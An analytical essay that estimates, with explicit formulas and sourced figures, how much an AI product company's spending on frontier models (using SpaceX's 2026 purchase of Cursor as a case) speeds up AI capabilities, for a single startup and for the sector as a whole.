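In June 2026 SpaceX, a frontier AI developer, announced that it would buy Cursor, which had been a customer of frontier developers. It completed the purchase on 14 August. According to Fortune, SpaceX said it wanted to work with Cursor's team "to advance our frontier AI capabilities". Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX has since brought together the two companies' product and model teams.

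On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff date of 12 November, and said it would not give Cursor any future models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

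Cutting off Cursor would probably have cost OpenAI little revenue. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts. Anthropic was ready to take over OpenAI's share of the work. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor.

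OpenAI never carried out the plan. On 12 November it announced a temporary extension with no end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product and adds its newest ones, including GPT-6 Astra. According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026), the agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms.

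The purchase moved people, money and data into frontier development, but that doesn't necessarily make stronger AI arrive sooner. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. In July SpaceX had released Grok 4.5, which it trained alongside Cursor and which Musk called "Opus-class". The Opus models had been Anthropic's best until recently, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). As with open-weight models, catching up with a leader doesn't change when an ability first appeared. But a stronger SpaceX could push the leaders to move faster, or use its enormous supply of chips to overtake them.

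If Cursor hadn't existed, SpaceX would also have looked for help elsewhere, either from another coding company or by hiring more individual engineers. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, argues that SpaceX wouldn't have needed to pay so much for an outside team if xAI's own models had been competitive. Cursor's contribution is therefore how much more its team, users and data helped than the next best option would have. That could be a lot, but it is less than the $60bn price suggests.

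### Larger markets and founders who reason alike

The argument that someone else would have built the product assumes that the market stays the same size. A new company can enlarge it by lowering prices, advertising to people who had never considered such a product, or serving customers whom existing products didn't suit well. Economists call the sales a newcomer takes from existing firms "business stealing", and only the rest of its sales enlarge the market.

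For ordinary apps, most of a new company's sales may be taken from rivals. In the marketplaces that Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied, total use of new apps didn't rise with the number of new apps, so a newcomer there apparently competes for a roughly fixed amount of attention. Coding tools look different. Cursor's revenue quadrupled while Claude Code was also growing fast, so the two clearly weren't dividing a fixed number of customers, though better models probably explain much of that growth.

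The argument can also fail when many founders use it at once, as with the two calorie apps that could each serve the whole market. Someone who advises every founder considering such an app should therefore count the founders' combined effect.

How much this changes the answer depends on the group's size relative to the rest of the field. If 50 people worried about AI risk decide not to found companies, while 10,000 other companies exist, the others can still serve most of the customers. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, in which 10,000 companies together bring AI forward by a year, removing 50 of them would delay AI by about 22 hours. That is 26 minutes per company, the same as the effect of removing only one. The single-company estimate therefore applies to each member of a small group of like-minded founders, but not to a law or a boycott that would affect most of the sector.

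### Setting the counterfactual share

The counterfactual share is the fraction of a company's spending on frontier models that developers wouldn't otherwise have received. It can be written as

*c* = 1 − *r* × *k*,

where *r* is the fraction of the company's usage that customers would have got from other AI products, and *k* is what frontier developers would have earned from that usage for each dollar they earn from it now. If customers would have got 90% of the usage elsewhere and the other products would have paid developers 90 cents on the dollar, *c* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

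A founder can estimate *r* by asking likely customers what they would use if her product didn't exist, counting general chatbots and the developers' own products among the answers. She can estimate *k* by checking which models those products use. Both estimates should cover the same period, such as five years, and include rivals that would probably appear in that time. A founder who can already name two products that do the same job should treat hers as a copy. If there are none, she should assume someone else would have built it about a year later, because AI products attract imitators quickly, unless she has a specific reason to think nobody else would try.

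The ranges below are judgements. They assume that the alternatives use similar models, and they cover five years.

| | Usage available elsewhere (*r*) | Developers' income from it (*k*) | Counterfactual share (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of existing products | 90% to 100% | 0.9 to 1.1 | −10% to 20% |
| Product that arrives a year early | 65% to nearly 100% | about 1 | 0% to 35% |
| Product that opens a new market | 20% to 60% | about 1 | 40% to 80% |

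If the alternatives would mostly run on open-weight models, *k* falls towards zero and the share approaches 100%, even for a copy. The share covers only payments for models, so a company that trains its own models or sells its team to a frontier developer needs a separate estimate of what that developer would have done without it.

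## How large the effect of one company is

In the 2022 forum dispute over AI startups, the original poster estimated that a successful startup, worth perhaps $10bn, would bring advanced AI forward by a few weeks at most. The estimate was for a company that applies existing models and does no work on making them generally smarter. The poster weighed the money against the lost time. Money can pay more people to work on AI safety at once, but some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring can't fully make up for the lost weeks. The poster seemed willing to give up three weeks for $10bn, partly because safety research might get easier once people have advanced systems to experiment on.

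A critic replied that the time lost could be months or years, because better scaffolds and APIs would let a weaker AI system do serious damage, the startup would add to the hype, and investors or staff might push it into building very powerful AI itself. The critic also argued that a startup that makes $10bn must have had an unusually large influence, so its effect on AI would probably be unusual too. The critic might have given up one day for $10bn, but not two days for $20bn, because alignment research was short of talent and time, not funding.

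They were partly measuring different things, since the critic was counting the time until AI becomes dangerous, not the time until stronger models arrive. The critic also expected that the effect would probably be small but could be large. If a startup has a 95% chance of speeding AI up by one day and a 5% chance of speeding it up by six months, the average speedup is about ten days, even though most such startups would speed it up by only one. The author later retracted the post and may no longer hold the estimate of a few weeks.

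Neither side used the company's size to estimate the effect. Anthropic's financial accounts now make a rough estimate possible, at least for the effect of money.

### From spending to time

For a company that is small compared with the industry, the proportional speed-up in AI progress is about

*e* × *R* × *c* × (*m* + *k*) / *B*.

- *R* is the company's yearly spending on frontier developers' models.
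- *c* is the counterfactual share, the part of that spending that developers would not otherwise have received.
- *m* is the share of each extra dollar that the vendor spends on research.
- *k* is the extra outside capital spent on research for each dollar of revenue.
- *B* is yearly spending on frontier research.
- *e* is the elasticity of progress, the percentage by which progress speeds up when research spending rises by 1%.

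Multiplying *R* by *c* gives the new money that reaches developers, and multiplying that by *m* + *k* gives the extra research it pays for. Dividing by *B* gives the extra research as a share of all frontier research. If the result is 1%, a year of the company's spending brings AI forward by 1% of a year, or 3.65 days.

The formula assumes that the money turns into research within the year, that it buys chips at the usual price, and that the extra research is as useful as the rest. It also assumes that the company doesn't change the other inputs, which is reasonable for a calorie app.

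A simple first estimate uses *c* = 0.3, *m* = 0.66, *k* = 0, *e* = 1 and *B* = $12bn, Anthropic's annual rate of spending on research compute in early 2026. A company that spends $1 million a year on models then adds $198,000 to research, about 1/60,000 of *B*. This brings AI forward by about nine minutes for each year of spending. A company that spends $1bn a year brings it forward by six days for each year of spending.

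The arithmetic is right, but the inputs don't match. The 66 cents is what Anthropic had left after paying to serve customers and for partner fees and marketing. It also has to cover salaries and administration, whereas the $12bn includes only compute. Anthropic spent about 36 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute for research and internal use, so *m* should be about 0.35.

The $12bn is also out of date. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter was 382% higher than a year earlier. If two-thirds of that spending still went to research and internal use, Anthropic was spending about $26bn a year on them.

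Another problem with using one developer's budget is that speeding up one developer doesn't always change when an ability first appears. Suppose three developers are equally likely to reach an ability first, and one of them gains a week. That week matters only about a third of the time, so the ability appears about a third of a week earlier on average. Dividing by the combined research budgets of all three developers gives the same answer.

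No one publishes an industry-wide figure for *B*, but public estimates give rough limits. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50bn on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half of that goes on research, OpenAI and Anthropic together spend at least $45bn a year, which is the lower limit. For the upper limit, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The five therefore probably had at most about four times as much as OpenAI. Four times OpenAI's 2026 budget is $200bn, and if half goes on research, the upper limit is $100bn. The calculations below use $75bn.

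Most of this money doesn't go on training the models developers release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that developers also pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models they never release. A product company's payments are therefore more likely to fund an experiment than the training of a released model.

### How strongly progress responds to research spending

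The hardest input to estimate is *e*. If it is 1, doubling research spending doubles the pace of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a lower value. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes, for illustration, an elasticity of 0.5 for research compute, which means a developer needs four times as much compute to double its research speed.

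Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate a related quantity, the long-run return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute to reach the same ability. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates,

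ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

This result means that 1% more research effort, kept up for years, eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient than they would have been, not that *e* is 1. The pace of progress rises at first, then falls back as the next improvements get harder.

The estimate is also rough, because outsiders don't know how developers divide their research budgets. Cunningham and his co-authors quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the return on that effort has fallen below 1.

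Developers also have to spend their money on a useful mix of chips and researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily chips and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the developers used far more of it per employee. From the size of that shift, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make chips and researchers easy to swap.

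But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its best models, the estimate fell to about zero. In that case, adding researchers would achieve nothing without also adding experiments, and vice versa. Their data can't settle which estimate is right, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments.

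The growth of spending gives a simpler upper limit on the effect. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Suppose all frontier research spending grows at that rate, and something permanently raises it by 1%. Spending then reaches every level 2.6 days earlier than it would have. If growing inputs are what drive progress, each new model can arrive at most 2.6 days earlier, however many years the extra 1% continues. An *e* of 1 would give 3.65 days in the first year alone, which already exceeds that limit.

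Forecasts of the effects of slower compute growth give a similar range. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and developers improve algorithms by running experiments. Because both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead.

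They checked part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of different sizes trained with the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. Horizons lengthened fairly regularly with compute, by about 0.45% for each 1% increase. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Also, two families aren't much evidence for the whole industry.

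These growth-rate results also give a rough value for *e*. The horizon was doubling every seven months, so it took about 1.4 days to grow by 0.45%. With a permanent 1% increase in training compute, a given horizon would therefore arrive about 1.4 days sooner if algorithms stayed the same. The paper's other figures give a gain of about 1.8 days if the extra compute also improves algorithms but the number of researchers doesn't change, and 2.7 days if algorithms depend only on experiments. Spread over one year, these gains correspond to an *e* of about 0.4 to 0.75.

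A value of 0.5 is a reasonable middle estimate, and 0.2 to 1 covers most of the uncertainty. The low end allows for the possibility that extra spending mainly raises prices.

AI models that do AI research could make a head start more important. If progress sped up without any growth in chips or staff, a developer's one-day lead could last instead of fading. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since early 2025. That estimate assumes that Claude made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive while gaining 16 points on the index, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. They think the true value is rising, though, so the head start from extra spending may fade less in future.

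### A million dollars and a billion dollars

With *c* = 0.3, *m* = 0.35, *k* = 0.15, *B* = $75bn and *e* = 0.5, a company that spends $1m a year on models speeds up AI progress by about one part in a million. Each year of that spending brings later advances forward by about 32 seconds. For a company that spends $1bn a year, the figure is about nine hours.

Both results are about a sixteenth of the first attempt's. The larger research budget accounts for most of the reduction, and the lower *e* cuts the results by a further half.

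If the company's spending stays the same, its effect shrinks each year. If *B* quadruples every year, the same $1 million buys 8 seconds in the second year and 2 seconds in the third, and the total never exceeds about 42 seconds, however many years the company keeps spending. Research budgets may not keep growing that fast, but Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals alone would cost about $103bn a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. A startup would have to increase its spending as fast as *B* grows to keep its share.

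The table changes one input at a time for the company that spends $1bn, starting from nine hours.

| Input | Low value | Time gained | High value | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual share (*c*) | −0.1 | −3 hours | 0.8 | 23 hours |
| Outside capital (*k*) | 0 | 6 hours | 0.87 | 21 hours |
| Elasticity of progress (*e*) | 0.2 | 4 hours | 1 | 18 hours |
| Vendor's research share (*m*) | 0.15 | 5 hours | 0.66 | 14 hours |
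| Industry research (*B*) | $100bn | 7 hours | $45bn | 15 hours |

The counterfactual share matters most. It is the only input that can turn the speed-up into a delay, and the one a founder can learn most about. The high value of *k* is based on the assumptions that all the cash Anthropic raised in November 2026 depended on its sales, and that two-thirds of the cash goes to research. Even if that were true, a company would attract this capital once, not every year. With all five inputs at their high values, the company would bring AI forward by about ten days.

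At the middle values, a company would need to spend about $110 million a year on models to speed up AI capabilities by an hour, and $2.7 billion to speed them up by a day. Very few companies spend close to that much. Financial Express reports that around 250 of Anthropic's customers paid it at least $10 million each over twelve months, and a company that spends $10 million speeds up capabilities by about five minutes. Anthropic's five largest customers spent at an average rate of about $2.2 billion a year each, enough for 19 hours. Sacra reports that no customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, so none can have sped up capabilities by more than about a day and a half through its payments to Anthropic. Some of the five may be large employers rather than product companies.

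The $10bn startup from the 2022 dispute is much smaller than the largest customers. SpaceX paid $60bn for Cursor, about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue of roughly $4bn. At that ratio, a $10bn company has revenue of about $670m a year. If it spends half of this on models, it speeds up AI by about three hours a year.

The estimate of a few weeks was more reasonable in 2022, when research budgets were far smaller. If they had totalled $1bn (an invented figure) and the other inputs had been the same, the startup would have brought AI forward by about nine days a year. But almost no company founded in 2022 could reach that size immediately, and research budgets grew as these companies did.

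### Why the sector is a different calculation

The same formula probably gives much too low a result when applied to all product companies at once. They spend perhaps $7bn to $18bn a year on Anthropic's models, so the formula gives a gain of three to seven days, plus a further gain from their payments to other developers.

The main problem is the counterfactual share, which is low for one calorie app because its users can move to a rival. If no product companies existed, those users would have only the developers' own products, software they built themselves, or nothing. Investors would also have much less evidence that people will pay for AI, so *k* would change too. Developers might order fewer chips, which would make chips cheaper for the remaining buyers.

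The formula is also less accurate for large changes, because the effect of spending isn't linear. With *e* = 0.5, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research spending. A 20% cut in spending therefore slows progress by 10.6%, close to the formula's 10%. An 80% cut slows it by 55%, compared with the formula's 40%. The error is small unless the sector pays for most frontier research.

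A better starting point is how much research depends on product companies' money. By 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying enough to cover its research compute, and product companies supplied perhaps 20% to 50% of its revenue. If Anthropic lost that revenue and cut research in proportion, it would do 20% to 50% less research. OpenAI's customers covered only 38% of its costs in 2025, and about 14% of its revenue came from its API, so product companies paid for at most about 5% of its spending. Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for research from their other businesses, so 5% may be a fair guess for them too.

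If Anthropic does about a third of frontier research, losing all the product companies would reduce total frontier research by 10% to 20%. The loss would be smaller if some of their customers bought directly from the developers, and larger if investors were discouraged. Allowing for both effects, a plausible range is 5% to 30%.

The delay from having no product companies depends on whether they affect the level of research spending or its growth rate. If spending without them were 10% to 20% lower at every point but still quadrupled each year, it would reach any given level four to eight weeks later, and the delay would stay that long. The wider range of 5% to 30% gives a delay of about two weeks to three months.

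If spending grew more slowly, the delay would keep getting longer. For example, if spending tripled each year instead of quadrupling, three years' growth would take about 3.8 years, a delay of more than nine months. Whitfill and colleagues forecast much longer delays using OpenAI's own 2025 projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In their model, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. If bigger models bring diminishing returns, as the levelling off in their data hints, the delay even for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

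Those forecasts cover a slowdown from any cause, so they don't show that losing product companies would cause one. Cunningham and colleagues include the relevant feedback loop in their theory, in which better AI brings in more revenue and developers use it to buy more compute for the next model. But they also note that developers have funded most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with current revenue, as Anthropic still did in early 2025.

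The level effect is therefore the better guide to what the sector has done so far, and it suggests an acceleration of weeks to a few months. Over the rest of the decade, the growth effect could become more important. CNN Chile reports that about half of Anthropic's compute commitments, $447.5bn, fall before the end of 2030. Anthropic will struggle to pay for that and order more compute unless its revenue keeps growing quickly, and product companies are some of its main customers.

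### When extra money buys little

All these estimates assume that developers can buy more research at roughly the usual price. If half of any extra spending only raises the price of chips, every result above is halved. The Tribune reported that Anthropic expected to use more of its expensive short-term capacity in the near future.

Still, frontier developers with more money can get more of the existing chips even when factories can't make more. The top five probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can gain compute by outbidding other users. They gain less as a group if they are mostly bidding against each other. When Anthropic uses its customers' payments to rent chips that OpenAI would otherwise have rented, Anthropic's research speeds up and OpenAI's slows down.

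Power and permission to build can take longer to get than chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that at least 20 US data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85bn were cancelled over three years. A developer can offer a town more money or build somewhere else, but either takes time. If these constraints limit how fast computing capacity grows for several years, a product company's spending mostly determines who gets to use the available capacity.

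A developer may also stop training because it doesn't trust its safeguards, and more revenue won't make the model safer to train. Suppose a developer responsible for a third of frontier research stops all its research for two weeks. With *e* = 0.5, this delays progress by about two and a half days. A product company would have to spend $7bn a year on models to make up for that delay. Revenue could still matter if competition for customers makes the developer restart sooner, but the formula doesn't include that.

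### Effects that have nothing to do with payments

The formula also leaves out data, techniques, tools and the movement of people. For most product companies these effects are small, but so is the effect of their payments. A coding tool that made every frontier researcher 1% more productive would speed up progress by two days a year, and a company would have to spend $5.5bn on models to have the same effect.

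Even a calorie app can affect AI progress more through the people it hires than through the money it pays for models. Suppose frontier developers employ 5,000 researchers in total (an invented figure), and progress grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's rule. Losing one average researcher for a year would then delay AI by about 58 minutes. Suppose also that the app's ten employees would together have done half a researcher's work at these developers, and that the people hired in their place are 90% as good. The company then delays AI by about three minutes a year, more than five times the 32 seconds by which spending $1 million on models speeds AI up. A small product company could therefore slow AI down slightly, depending on who its employees are.

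A small chance of a large effect can outweigh both. If a startup has one chance in 10,000 of becoming a company that speeds AI up by a month, that chance adds more than four minutes to its average effect. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a new company, but a founder can at least judge whether her company is more like Cursor or more like a calorie app.
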